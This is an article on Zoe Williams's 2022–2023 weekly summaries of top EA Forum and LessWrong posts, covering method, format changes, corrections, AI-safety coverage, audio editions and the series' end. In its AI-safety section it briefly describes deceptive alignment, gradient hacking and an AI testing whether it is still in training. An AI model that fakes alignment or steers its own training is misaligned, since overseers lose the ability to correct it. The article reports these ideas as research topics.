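# Zoe Williams's Weekly Summaries of the EA Forum and LessWrong, 2022–2023

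## How the summaries began and how each issue was made

Between August 2022 and May 2023, Zoe Williams published 30 posts that summarized the most upvoted recent writing on two discussion sites, the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong. Most of the posts covered a single week, and most had some version of the title "EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary".

The Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum) is the main online discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. LessWrong (LW) is a site about rationality and artificial intelligence. It hosts much of the writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Some authors publish the same post on both sites, which is called crossposting. Readers on each site vote on posts, and votes by established users count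 for more. A post's resulting score is called its karma.

Williams worked for Rethink Priorities (RP), a research organisation whose subjects include animal welfare, global health and the risks of advanced AI. RP supported the series throughout.

### A private task made public

Williams was executive research assistant to Peter Wildeford, one of RP's leaders, and part of the job was to summarise Wildeford's weekly reading. In the first issue, posted on 30 August 2022, Williams described the series as growing out of that task. Williams shared the summaries because the volume of posts on both forums was growing, which was welcome but made it hard to keep up. The one-line description on the series' collection page, *Weekly Forum Summaries*, mentions only summaries of the top posts by karma, not Wildeford's reading.

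### Choosing and condensing the posts

Williams set out the method in the first issue. Each Sunday Williams used one search link per site to find the week's posts with more than 40 karma, and read or skimmed them all. Williams summarised those that seemed relevant to Wildeford and listed the rest by title under "Didn't Summarize", because they were off topic, their titles were informative enough, or they were summarised under the other forum. Most technical AI posts were also only listed, since Williams did not feel qualified to summarise them. The last section covered Twitter, where Williams skimmed five lists on AI, effective altruism, forecasting, national security and science. The first issue's Twitter items included a new British research funding agency with £800 million in funding and a plan for satellites that would connect directly to mobile phones.

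The Sunday cut-off favoured posts from early in the week. A post from Saturday had about a day to reach 40 karma, while one from the previous Sunday had a week. Williams partly allowed for this by letting very popular late posts go into the following issue, but a moderately popular late post could presumably miss both issues.

Anyone with the links could repeat the karma step, but the relevance step was a judgement about what one particular reader needed to know. The public could check that judgement only by looking through the list of leftover posts. In the first issue, the list included an account of translating *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk, into Czech, and a paper on treating seasonal depression with extremely bright light. Williams asked authors not to read the list as a judgement of quality.

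This second test seems to have loosened with time. *EA & LW Forum Summaries (9th Jan to 15th Jan 23′)* (2023) summarises 29 posts under the main topic headings and leaves only three unsummarised. None of the three seems to have been left out because of Wildeford's interests. One was an open discussion thread, one linked to an allegation about a grant, and one retold the boy who cried wolf as an incident report. Williams still referred readers to the first issue for the method, so if the Wildeford test had been dropped, the published description was out of date.

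The summaries ran from a single sentence to several paragraphs. Williams condensed Social Change Lab's six months of research on protest movements into two short paragraphs, keeping the headline ranges (shifts of 2–10% in public opinion and 1–6% in voting). Where an author had already written a short abstract, Williams often reprinted it, marked as the author's own and sometimes as "lightly edited". A few summaries came from credited third parties, such as a commenter or an animal advocacy digest. Williams also flagged some weak spots. In a note above the summary of a long critique of the charity evaluator GiveWell's cost-effectiveness model, Williams warned of having only skimmed the piece and possibly missed parts of it.

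In the first issue, Williams wrote only that a post on the Animal Welfare Fund's grants reviewed those made in March and April 2022. A reader objected that this added nothing to the title, and Williams agreed. Williams had decided partway through not to summarise the post, but forgot to move it to the other list.

### Changes of format

A reader prompted the first change by asking for authors' names beside the titles, to save a click. Williams added them in the second issue. The first issue had itself passed 40 karma, so Williams listed it in the second under "Didn't Summarize", with the remark "avoiding recursion!"

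By September 2022, issues opened with a short selection of curated readings for people without time to read the whole issue. Each reading appeared again further down under its own heading, as Williams confirmed to a reader on LessWrong after forgetting to include the explanation. Williams chose the readings independently of the EA Forum's separate "curated" label. In the issue for 31 October to 6 November, the three picks were a report on measuring the effects of lobbying, a study of the welfare of farmed shrimps, and the introduction to RP's project on comparing the welfare of different species. Williams, an RP employee, was therefore recommending RP's work in a series that RP supported. RP was named both at the top of the issue and in the summary of the project, so an attentive reader could see the connection.

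The layout also changed in response to events. On 11 November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a major funder of effective altruist projects, filed for bankruptcy. Williams opened that week's issue with an explanation of the collapse, then listed some thirty posts about it, nearly all by title alone. The next two issues had a section on FTX, and the issue of 6 December added a temporary section for charity recommendations and organisations' year-end reviews.

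The largest redesign came in the issue for 9–15 January 2023, when Williams merged the separate EA Forum and LessWrong halves and sorted everything by topic, citing the growth of crossposting. Until then, each half had its own headings, and a crosspost needed a summary in one half and a pointer in the other. The new headings covered philosophy, existential risks (including AI), animal welfare, global health, job openings, community matters and life advice.

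At the same time Williams raised the karma threshold, citing "karma inflation", a general rise in scores that lets more posts past a fixed threshold over time. Williams said the threshold would keep rising but gave no figure. *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 6th 19th Feb 2023* (2023), a double issue, used a threshold of 130, which Williams called higher than usual. The ordinary weekly threshold in early 2023 was therefore above 40 and below 130.

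The January issue partly offset the higher karma bar by adding a section called "Special Mentions" for posts that fell below it but that Williams thought important or undervalued. The first three were a survey of methods for detecting new pathogens early, a report on one-to-one calls for newcomers to effective altruism, and a list of almost 300 web domains free for anyone to use. The section let Williams include posts that the karma bar would have excluded, whereas the curated readings had only re-ranked posts that voters already favoured. The curated readings are missing from the January issue and from *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 16th 22nd Jan 23* (2023) a week later.

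The Twitter section had already gone by then. The issue for 31 October to 6 November had only two Twitter entries, one on an OpenAI product and one on Russia's return to the Ukrainian grain deal, and the issue for 12–18 December had no Twitter section. Williams did not mention this when listing the January changes. The "Didn't Summarize" list lasted at least into the issue for 9–15 January, but it is not clear when, or whether, Williams dropped it.

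The title changed on 17 April 2023 with *Summaries of top forum posts 27th March to 16th April*, which dropped the forums' initials and the word "weekly". In the note at the top of that issue, Williams explained the three-week gap but not the change of title. The remaining three issues kept the new title.

### Corrections

Williams expected to make mistakes with so many posts to summarize, said so in the first issue, and asked authors to comment or send a message if a summary misrepresented them. One summary in that issue confused a reader. It condensed a book-length report on climate change, written as part of the research for *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill's 2022 book on the moral importance of the long-term future. The summary said that warming was likely to be lower than people once thought, with a 5% chance of more than four degrees, and that the main long-term danger lay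 in tipping points. Its last sentence said that the report's author considered climate change one of the most important long-term problems but advised people to focus mainly on other risks because those were more neglected. The reader asked whether a "not" was missing.

Williams reread the report's conclusion and rewrote the sentence to say that climate change was still important, but less so than some other global catastrophic risks, such as biological ones, which were both more neglected and larger in scale.

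Williams explained the mistake more fully in a comment on LessWrong, tracing it to one sentence in the report. The sentence said that other catastrophic risks were more pressing to work on at the margin because they were so much more neglected. On its own, that could mean that climate change was as big a problem as any other, only less neglected, but the report's wider conclusion also ranked it lower on size. The correction therefore changed the substance of the summary, and the reader's guess about the missing "not" was close to right. Williams also attributed the error partly to unclear phrasing. It was a natural error for someone reading many posts against a weekly deadline, since a quotable sentence near the end of a long report is easily mistaken for its whole conclusion.

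Around December 2022 and January 2023, Williams tried to catch such errors earlier by posting individual summaries as comments beneath the original posts, inviting edits and linking to the series. In some of these comments, Williams said the summary would appear in that week's issue, which gave the post's author a chance to object before it went out. At least one person did, and Williams edited the text. There is no count of the summaries checked this way, and an author who didn't reply may have approved or may not have seen the comment.

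### The calendar

The archive page for the series, the EA Forum's *Weekly Summaries (project)* (2022), lists 29 issues and three related posts. It omits a 30th issue, covering 31 October to 6 November and posted on 8 November 2022, which appears in the EA Forum's day-by-day archive (2022) and among Williams's posts on LessWrong. Posts reach such an archive page through a tag, so most likely nobody tagged this one. The table gives the posting dates in universal time and the EA Forum's estimate of reading time.

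| No. | Period covered | Posted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21–27 Aug 2022 | 30 Aug | 11 |
| 2 | 28 Aug–3 Sep | 6 Sep | 14 |
| 3 | 5–11 Sep | 12 Sep | 14 |
| 4 | 12–18 Sep | 19 Sep | 13 |
| 5 | 19–25 Sep | 28 Sep | 19 |
| 6 | 26 Sep–9 Oct | 10 Oct | 14 |
| 7 | 10–16 Oct | 17 Oct | 16 |
| 8 | 17–23 Oct | 25 Oct | 13 |
| 9 | 24–30 Oct | 1 Nov | 14 |
| 10 | 31 Oct–6 Nov | 8 Nov | 18 |
| 11 | 7–13 Nov | 16 Nov | 14 |
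| 12 | 14–27 Nov | 29 Nov | 20 |
| 13 | 28 Nov–4 Dec | 6 Dec | 17 |
| 14 | 5–11 Dec | 13 Dec | 18 |
| 15 | 12–18 Dec | 20 Dec | 17 |
| 16 | 19 Dec–8 Jan 2023 | 9 Jan | 8 |
| 17 | 9–15 Jan | 18 Jan | 13 |
| 18 | 16–22 Jan | 23 Jan | 9 |
| 19 | 23–29 Jan | 31 Jan | 13 |
| 20 | 30 Jan–5 Feb | 7 Feb | 14 |
| 21 | 6–19 Feb | 21 Feb | 14 |
| 22 | 20–26 Feb | 27 Feb | 14 |
| 23 | 27 Feb–5 Mar | 6 Mar | 11 |
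| 24 | 6–12 Mar | 14 Mar | 12 |
| 25 | 13–19 Mar | 20 Mar | 14 |
| 26 | 20–26 Mar | 27 Mar | 6 |
| 27 | 27 Mar–16 Apr | 17 Apr | 12 |
| 28 | 17–23 Apr | 24 Apr | 8 |
| 29 | 24–30 Apr | 2 May | 10 |
| 30 | 1–7 May | 9 May | 11 |

The issues span 37 weeks, which fits the "~8 months" Williams gave in the closing notice, *Hiatus EA and LW post summaries*. The dates in their titles cover every day of that span except Sunday 4 September 2022, when Williams switched from weeks starting on Sunday to weeks starting on Monday. No issue came out more than three days after its period ended.

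Five issues cover more than one week; three cover two weeks and two cover three. Williams attributed the longer periods in November, February and April to travel or leave, and the issue that ended on 8 January was a holiday edition. Longer periods meant more posts, so Williams kept the length down by raising the karma threshold, to 70 for the two weeks in November and to 150 for the three weeks over the holidays. The holiday edition took eight minutes to read, making it one of the shortest in the series.

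Ordinary issues also got shorter, from an average of between 15 and 16 minutes for the 15 issues before the holidays to between 11 and 12 for the 14 after. The higher threshold probably explains part of the drop, but the autumn issues had also printed their curated readings twice.

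## How the issues presented AI safety

Williams left most technical AI posts unsummarised in the first issue, but about a third of the summaries still concerned AI. These covered, among other things, OpenAI's plan for aligning its models, a list of 26 research outputs that the alignment researcher Richard Ngo wanted to see, and a thread of guesses about what GPT-4, then unreleased, would be unable to do. Posts such as "Finding Goals in the World Model" appeared in a list at the end, without summaries.

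### Technical posts

The exclusion lasted about a week. In the second issue, *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (28 Aug − 3 Sep 22’)* (2022), Williams summarized a post by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger about deceptive alignment, in which a model tries to look aligned during training because that serves some other goal. Hubinger thought that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, was likely to produce such models, because getting the right answers for the wrong reasons is simpler than understanding what the trainers want. Williams wrote above the summary, "bit technical, unsure if I summarized correctly".

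In the same issue, Williams listed "Simulators", by the pseudonymous writer janus, with only the author's one-line description. This was an awkward omission because later posts, some of which Williams summarised, used the idea that a language model simulates characters. One author argued that the idea should not reassure anyone about alignment. Another post, "Cyborgism", which janus co-wrote, appears in *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 6th 19th Feb 2023*. It proposed using language models as simulators that extend a human researcher's thinking, instead of turning them into autonomous research assistants.

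In *EA & LW Forums Weekly Summary (24 − 30th Oct 22′)* (2022), all three unsummarised LessWrong posts were technical. Two were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained network performs internally. Williams did summarise a guide to the linear algebra, probability, calculus and programming that newcomers to the field need, so readers could learn how to enter it but not much about its findings.

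A week later Williams summarised a post by Sam Marks that disputed a DeepMind paper. The paper reported that a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, had learned a reinforcement learning algorithm from records of another system's training. Marks argued that the training tasks were so similar to each other and to the final task that the network could have succeeded without learning such an algorithm. Most of the summary is in Marks's words, lightly edited.

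The largest departure from the original rule came in *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 23rd 29th Jan 23* (2023). Four of its nine AI items were technical, and the hardest was about gradient hacking, in which a hypothetical part of a network steers the training process towards its own goal. The post argued that this would be extremely difficult under an idealised version of gradient descent, which adjusts everything in the network at once and so leaves little room for a part with other aims. Practical shortcuts, such as capping the size of each adjustment, give such a part some opportunities. Better training algorithms would therefore make models both more capable and safer in this respect.

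Williams kept the whole chain of reasoning and this time added no warning about possible misreading. The summary uses "i.i.d data" and "mesaoptimizers" without explaining them, so it suited readers who already knew the terms. The next item is easier to follow. Researchers had trained a GPT model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, then altered its internal activations. They concluded that the model kept a representation of the board and used it to choose legal moves. Williams included a critic's reply that the experiment showed only that the model could play legally.

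Williams never became comfortable with all of the technical material. The issue for 16–22 January gave only the title of a post on why neural networks generalise, with the remark "highly technical post". But by then the first issue's disclaimer about technical posts no longer described Williams's practice.

Williams also published some technical summaries outside the issues. In a comment on LessWrong, Williams condensed a researcher's progress report on an alignment plan. The researcher had earlier given the plan a better than even chance of working before AI killed everyone. In late 2022 the researcher put 40% on the field converging, within one or two years, on decoding the internal language of neural networks. Another comment summarized a post that opposed keeping an AI safe by making it unsure whether it is still in training. The author objected that anyone who understood an AI's mind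 well enough to defeat every test of reality it might run could use that knowledge to build a friendly AI instead of fooling it. In mid-March 2023 Williams published a separate digest, *AI Safety*, billed as "7 months of discussion in 17 minutes", which also appeared on the AI Alignment Forum.

### Where AI stood in the layout

In 2022, an AI post's position in an issue depended first on whether it came from LessWrong or the EA Forum. The LessWrong half of the second issue opened with the heading "AI Meta & Methodologies". By late October, AI posts still came first in that half but no longer had their own heading. AI posts from the EA Forum were scattered. In the issue for 31 October to 6 November, an appeal for product builders to work on AI safety appeared among the job openings, and a review of a summer course on machine learning safety appeared among community matters.

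After the two halves merged in January 2023, AI posts were listed under "Existential Risks (including AI)". All six posts under that heading in *EA & LW Forum Summaries (9th Jan to 15th Jan 23′)* were about AI, as were all five in *EA and LW Forum Weekly Summary 16th 22nd Jan 23*. Several had little to do with existential risk. One was a man's account of falling in love with a chatbot on the site Character.ai, and another described an attempt to get GPT-3 to produce new ideas in the style of the economist Robin Hanson.

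The first merged issue with a plain "AI" heading appeared on 31 January and covered 23–29 January. A separate section, "Other Existential Risks", contained only a report on crisis hotlines between governments. Williams was still using the "AI" heading in February and at the end of April.

### Four issues compared

The table counts every summarised post once and leaves out the Twitter sections, the repeated curated readings and the unsummarised titles. It includes AI posts wherever Williams placed them. "Technical work" covers results, research plans and arguments about methods.

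| Issue | AI items | All items | Strategy and forecasts | Governance | Technical work | Opinion and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21–27 Aug 2022 | 10 | about 30 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 31 Oct–6 Nov 2022 | 10 | 46 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 9–15 Jan 2023 | 6 | 32 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 24–30 Apr 2023 | 9 | 22 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The figures for the last row come from *Summaries of top forum posts (24th − 30th April 2023)* (2023). Seven of the nine items were listed under "AI". The other two were a plea for clearer writing from alignment researchers and a list of mental health resources for people frightened by AI. Some items could have been sorted differently. The January governance item, for instance, is a warning about "safety-washing", in which companies overstate how much they care about safety.

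AI's share of items fell from about a third in August to under a fifth in January and then rose to about two fifths in April. The number of AI items was no higher in April than in the first issue, but the total number of items more than halved between November and April as Williams raised the karma threshold. The rise in share therefore doesn't show a response to ChatGPT and GPT-4, which came out in November 2022 and March 2023.

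Four issues out of thirty are also a small sample, which can mislead. The technical column has no items for 2023, although the issue for 23–29 January had four and the one for 6–19 February had at least three, including a study of a single neuron that GPT-2 Large relies on to predict the word "an". Each of the four sampled issues has little on governance.

### Attribution and tone

Many of the AI summaries credit their claims to "the author". Others begin with a verb such as "Argues" or "Suggests". Williams seldom commented on whether the arguments were good, and reprinted some authors' own abstracts with their enthusiasm intact. In the April issue, for example, three writers called Spain's three-year trial of the European Union's planned AI rules "a great opportunity" and proposed using it to test third-party audits and a database of AI incidents.

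Williams sometimes summarized opinions without attributing them in the text. In April 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued that predicting text is harder than imitating the people who wrote it. For example, a model would have to understand the science to predict the results section of a scientific paper. Williams presented this argument as fact, ending with the claim that a language model's training task is in many ways harder than being a human, and identified it as Yudkowsky's only in the byline.

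In the first issue, Williams more carefully summarized a post on whether AI could safely do alignment research itself. The summary listed three levels of automation and their status in August 2022: AI could already assist human researchers, could arguably make small original contributions, and could not yet build an aligned successor. It then gave five researchers' opinions. Nate Soares thought an AI capable of real help would already be dangerous, so building one was no easier than solving alignment. John Wentworth accepted AI as an assistant but not for the hard parts. Hubinger thought models that imitate researchers might work, provided someone could make sure they did not develop goals of their own. Ethan Perez was unsure but wanted to build tools that people could later plug powerful models into. Ngo considered AI help essential in the long run but recommended ordinary research for the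 time being.

Williams cut the post's already condensed account of each position to a few sentences, and warned that these were "summarized views of summarized views" that might not represent the researchers well. The summaries still convey the main disagreement, which is between Soares and Hubinger over whether a system can be clever enough to help with alignment without having goals that make it a threat.

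The summary of a Twitter exchange between Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, is shorter and leaves out more. LeCun proposed making AI systems steerable by having them optimise for set objectives while running, denied that matching those objectives to human values was especially hard, and told Yudkowsky to stop scaremongering. Yudkowsky replied that inner alignment was difficult and that LeCun was ignoring a real risk. Williams did not explain "inner alignment" there, though an earlier comment by Williams explained its failure well: "you wished for it right, but the program you got had ulterior motives". That explanation makes the disagreement easier to follow, since LeCun was describing how to give a system the right objective and Yudkowsky doubted that the trained system would really have it.

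The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had published the exchange as a transcript with a "brief response", according to the title, but the summary included none of the response. This omission kept the item even-handed, but readers learned little about why the two well-known people disagreed.

### Interest rates and AI timelines

In January 2023 Williams summarised a post by Basil Halperin, J. Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow on what financial markets implied about AI. They argued that people who expect to be far richer in a few years have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings. If markets were efficient and transformative AI were close, real interest rates (rates after inflation) should therefore be high. Because real rates were not high, they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong. If the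 market was wrong, philanthropists could borrow cheaply, and anyone could make money by betting that rates would rise.

Williams compressed this into two short paragraphs and kept both branches of the conclusion. The post's title refers to "aligned or unaligned AI", but the summary explains only the effect of explosive growth. It omits the other half of the argument, that people who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save.

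The issue for 24–30 April summarized the rebuttal, a post by an author called Jakob. Jakob argued that savvy investors had no incentive to bet on short timelines, because the bet would tie up their money until they were either dead or so rich that it made no difference. They might spend more in the meantime, but there were too few of them for this to move interest rates. Rates therefore reflected the expectations of upper-middle-class savers more than those of investors. Even savers who expected transformative AI soon might save more, not less, if they feared losing their jobs to it.

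In the April summary, Williams mentioned neither the January post nor its authors. The only visible link is the abbreviation EMH, for efficient-market hypothesis, which appears in both titles but which Williams explained in neither summary. Someone who started reading in March would have seen the reply but not the argument it responded to.

Halperin and his co-authors thought a bet on rising rates could pay, while Jakob thought the winnings would come too late to be of use. Which of them is right depends on when other investors start to expect transformative AI, which neither summary covers. If rates rose five years before transformative AI arrived, the bettor would have five years to enjoy the money, and Jakob's first objection would be much weaker. The series summarized both arguments, but its weekly format left readers to compare them.

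### Christiano's 46%

The same April issue has a summary of "My views on 'doom'" by Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. As of April 2023 Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. Williams gave the three parts:

- 22% for a takeover by AI;
- 9% for additional extinction risk from AI or the rapid change around it, for instance through more destructive war or terrorism;
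- 15% for other mistakes during a period of accelerated technological change, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

The parts add up to the total, so they do not overlap. Williams also kept the most important condition, that the ten years start when someone builds powerful AI, so the 46% is not a forecast for 2033.

The summary is less helpful on extinction. The word "additional" suggests that some of the 22% for takeover also involves people dying out, but Williams did not say how much. From these numbers alone, the chance of extinction could be anywhere between 9% and 31%. Williams also did not give reasons for the figures or say how firmly Christiano held them. A hurried reader could easily mistake 46% for the probability that AI kills everyone, which is a much stronger claim.

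Readers are more likely to confuse such numbers when they appear months apart. In the second issue, Williams had reported that the forecaster Eli Lifland put the risk from misaligned AI this century at about 44%, compared with 3% in William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Lifland's 44% could be mistaken for agreement with Christiano's 46%, but Lifland was estimating only the risk from misaligned AI. Christiano's comparable figure, for AI takeover, was 22%, and it covered a different period.

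Williams covered some forecasts more fully. In the issue for 23–29 January, the summary of Tom Davidson's draft report on AI "takeoff" defines the term as the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. It then gives Davidson's probabilities, conditional on AI reaching the second point by 2100, of about 10% for a takeoff in under three months, 25% for under a year, 50% for under three years and 80% for under ten. The summary also includes the amount of computing power the estimates assumed and the warning that the 10% figure was especially shaky.

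### Selection and balance

The individual summaries were close to neutral, and Williams treated sceptics of AI catastrophe the same as other writers. In the issue for 9–15 January, the safety researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds argued that high confidence in doom was unjustified, partly because the first transformative AI would not need perfect alignment if people could still switch it off. The following week's issue summarised Eli Dourado's argument that regulation and social obstacles would keep AI from transforming the economy soon.

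The series selected posts by karma, which measured what appealed to readers of two sites where concern about AI risk was common. In a post included in the issue for 23–29 January, Nuño Sempere took existential risk from AI seriously but distrusted the near-certainty of some believers, partly because people had put more effort into arguments for the risk than into arguments against it. Sempere also suspected social pressure, since people who moved to the San Francisco Bay Area often became more worried. Even an accurate summary of the most upvoted posts would pass on both distortions.

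Williams's reluctance to summarise technical work added a second bias, mainly in 2022. If Williams had summarised the technical posts left as titles in the table's two 2022 issues, technical work would have been the largest or joint largest category in August and about level with opinion in November. This reluctance does not explain the mix of categories in the 9–15 January issue, where none of the three unsummarised posts was technical. The April issue does not list unsummarised posts, so readers could not tell whether Williams had passed over any technical ones. Williams chose the special mentions freely, and the AI posts chosen in late January included two on strategy, a review of forecasts for transformative AI and a discussion of when "crunch time" for AI decisions might come.

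The issue for 27 March to 16 April 2023 opened its AI coverage with the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Williams quoted the demand and reported more than 2,000 signatures, including those of the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneurs Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. The only response in the summary was Yudkowsky's article for *Time*, which argued that the letter did not go far enough.

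None of the other AI summaries in that issue argues against a pause. The issue does include criticism from within the field, including an anonymous critique of Redwood Research (a safety lab that had received about $21 million) and an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner on how few people were working seriously on alignment. This criticism concerns how to do safety work better, not whether it is needed.

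In the issue for 24–30 April, more than a month after the letter came out, Williams included a one-sentence summary of an argument that a pause might backfire. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, suggested that large language models might level off before they became transformative. If so, halting giant training runs could push researchers towards inventing better algorithms, which might be the more dangerous route.

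## Audio and email editions, audience, and the end of the series

### The podcast

In a comment on the first issue, a reader suggested a podcast version read by a human. Williams had no time to make one but told readers they were welcome to. Coleman Snell made one, and its first episode came out on 25 September 2022, less than four weeks after the first issue.

Snell used an existing feed, Garrett Baker's *Effective Altruism Forum Podcast*. Baker and David Reinstein had started it as volunteers in July 2021 to read EA Forum posts aloud, but it had had no new episodes since January 2022. On the day of Snell's first episode, Reinstein commented on *The EA Forum Podcast is up and running* (2021) that human narrations were coming back "in some form or another", with new partners. Nine episodes of the summaries appeared on this feed.

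| Episode | Period covered (2022) | Uploaded | Length (min:sec) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | probably 12–18 Sep | 25 Sep | 19:17 |
| 2 | 19–25 Sep | 30 Sep | 27:54 |
| 3 | 26 Sep–9 Oct | 20 Oct | 22:09 |
| 4 | 10–16 Oct | 20 Oct | 24:09 |
| 5 | 17–23 Oct | 28 Oct | 16:51 |
| 6 | 24–30 Oct | 2 Nov | 24:47 |
| 7 | 31 Oct–6 Nov | 10 Nov | 26:33 |
| 8 | 7–13 Nov | 22 Nov | 28:35 |
| 9 | 14–27 Nov | 1 Dec | 36:32 |

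Snell read out only the EA Forum summaries and told listeners in the first episode that this kept the show short. Snell also mentioned the alternative of a higher karma threshold for both sites. In reply to feedback on LessWrong, Williams explained that episodes of about 20 minutes were easy to keep up with each week, and that LessWrong posts tended to be technical and hard to follow without the text. Williams thought they might do something for the LessWrong posts later. Even without those posts, only two of the nine episodes were under 20 minutes, and the average was about 25.

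Listeners missed much of the AI material because Snell skipped the LessWrong half, which opened with AI posts in the written issues of late 2022. Still, four of the 17 posts in the first episode were about AI, including one on what an AI-caused catastrophe could look like and David Roodman's thoughts on "biological anchors", a way of forecasting transformative AI from comparisons with the brain. Debates about how to align a model were more likely to be on LessWrong. Williams summarised each crosspost in only one half, so the audio edition could include it or leave it out.

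In January 2023, Williams merged the EA Forum and LessWrong halves of the summaries, so Snell could no longer omit LessWrong posts by dropping one half. The episode for 9–15 January was still titled "EA Forum Weekly Summaries", but it is not clear whether Snell continued to omit them.

Snell changed the running order of episode 8 to put news and discussion of FTX's collapse first. The notes on Baker's feed named people listeners could talk to and two sources of emergency funding. Episode 9, which covered two weeks, also had a list of resources near the end, including a round of small AI safety grants totaling $6,000.

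In December 2022 the EA Forum's team and the narration producer TYPE III AUDIO launched their own podcast feeds with the post *Announcing: EA Forum Podcast*. One feed carried only the summaries, and Williams began telling readers to search for "EA Forum Podcast (Summaries)". Reinstein welcomed the new feeds and offered to more or less close the volunteer feed to avoid confusion.

A directory's list of TYPE III AUDIO episodes gives lengths of 24 or 25 minutes for three of the next episodes and 13 minutes for the holiday edition. The list is unreliable in places. The first episode is listed as covering 19–25 September, but Williams posted that week's issue three days after Snell uploaded the episode. Two episodes are also numbered 9, so episode 10 was the eleventh.

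### The email edition

Williams offered the summaries by email through Substack from the first issue. The email edition was free and ran to 34 emails, according to Reletter's newsletter directory entry, *EA & LW Forum Weekly Summaries*. That is three more than the 30 issues and the closing notice combined, and the digest on AI safety from March 2023 may be one of the extras. The emails kept the old title, "EA & LW Forum Weekly Summary", for two issues after the forum posts dropped it.

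There is no public figure for subscribers or podcast downloads. Reletter offers a subscriber figure only to paying customers, and neither Williams nor RP seems to have published either number.

### Votes and readers

Karma is the best public evidence of the series' audience, though it measures votes rather than readers. As of April 2026, the 29 issues listed on the EA Forum's archive page had a median of 26 karma. Only three had passed 40, the threshold Williams first set for including posts in the summaries. They were the first issue (144), the second (42), and the one for 24–30 April 2023 (44).

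The first issue probably scored high partly because it announced a new service. Readers who liked the idea could vote for it once and then read the later issues without voting. Scores also fell over time, from a median of about 30 for the listed issues before the holiday edition to about 20 for those after it, even though Williams believed that scores on the forums were generally rising. The redesigned issue of January 2023 had the lowest score, 14. The decline was not steady, since four of the five issues from mid-March to the end of April scored 30 or more.

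The series also drew few comments. Eighteen of the 29 issues had none on the EA Forum, and the first issue received 14 of the series' 30 comments. These counts are a poor measure of how useful people found the summaries, since readers with something to say about a post would naturally comment on the post itself.

Williams's posts often scored lower on LessWrong than on the EA Forum. Six of them link to *Announcing*, where the list of links includes their scores on both sites.

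| Post | EA Forum | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|
| 28 Nov–4 Dec 2022 | 36 | 10 |
| 5–11 Dec | 27 | 7 |
| 12–18 Dec | 27 | 10 |
| 19 Dec–8 Jan 2023 | 24 | 11 |
| 9–15 Jan | 14 | 17 |
| Closing notice, 17 May | 51 | 14 |

The closing notice did better on the EA Forum than every listed issue except the first. One reader commented there that the summaries were helpful and well put together but almost never turned up, because they seldom got enough votes to stay on the front page for long. The reader thought the site should have made the summaries a built-in feature. The reader also wondered, without evidence, whether authors whose posts had been left out were downvoting the summaries.

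Low karma could therefore reduce the audience as well as reflect it. A weekly digest was most useful to people who did not visit the forum often, and they depended on the front page or a subscription to find it. Email and podcast subscribers could follow the whole series without opening the forum, and so without voting. The series may have had many more regular readers than one would estimate from its scores, or hardly any more.

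In *Summaries of top forum posts (17th − 23rd April 2023)* (2023), Williams asked readers to fill in a five-to-ten-minute survey, with a separate one for podcast listeners. The answers would directly influence RP's decisions on "whether and how to continue this project next year". The following week's email repeated the request. In the closing notice, Williams thanked everyone who had replied and called the answers "great input", but gave no results, and RP does not appear to have published them since.

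### The pause

On 17 May 2023, eight days after the last issue, Williams announced a new job at RP as an AI Governance and Strategy Research Manager. RP was therefore putting the summaries on hiatus while it worked out what they should look like and hired someone to run them. Williams expected this to take four to six months, until between mid-September and mid-November 2023. RP planned to keep the same email list and podcast channel, and Williams encouraged people to keep subscribing.

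In the meantime Williams recommended several newsletters and podcasts, though none did quite the same job. The EA Forum Digest, for example, recommended posts, while the Nonlinear Library used AI voices to read whole posts aloud from the EA Forum, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Readers who wanted a paragraph on each of the week's main posts from the EA Forum and LessWrong had no obvious alternative.

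Williams had written only of a pause, but on 30 May, 13 days after the notice, the EA Forum's audio team added a line to its podcast announcement saying that the summaries project "has been discontinued". In practice, the project did end. The archive lists no later issue by Williams, and there is no public sign of a successor, a restart or a formal closing notice from RP.

The only reason RP gave for the pause was Williams's new job, which doesn't explain why nobody took over. The survey shows that RP was already unsure about continuing three weeks before the notice. Low votes or the cost of the work may have discouraged RP from hiring a replacement, though nobody involved has said so publicly.

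### A version by GPT-4

On 23 August 2023, three months into the pause, a forum user called Hamish McDoodles posted a week of summaries written by GPT-4. McDoodles had meant to build the system with a co-author, Siao, but finished it in a day, before Siao could help. A set of scripts collected every post from the previous week with more than 50 karma on either site, had GPT-4 summarise each one, and put the results on a page with links. McDoodles estimated the cost at about $5, including experiments.

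The post contained 32 summaries, 16 from each site. It got 59 karma, more than any listed issue by Williams except the first. One commenter missed the weekly summaries "very much" and asked for a newsletter like Williams's.

Selection was based on karma alone, so GPT-4 also summarised technical posts of the kind Williams had often listed only by title. One was a proof of Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The summary gives the theorem, its connection to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem and the claim that computability theory makes the proof more intuitive, but no step of the proof. A newcomer would learn what the theorem is but not why it is true, so such a reader lost fairly little when Williams printed only a title.

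The system also put late posts at a disadvantage, as Williams's Sunday cut-off had done. In the LessWrong version, McDoodles and Siao proposed fixing this by waiting a week and summarising posts that were 7 to 14 days old.

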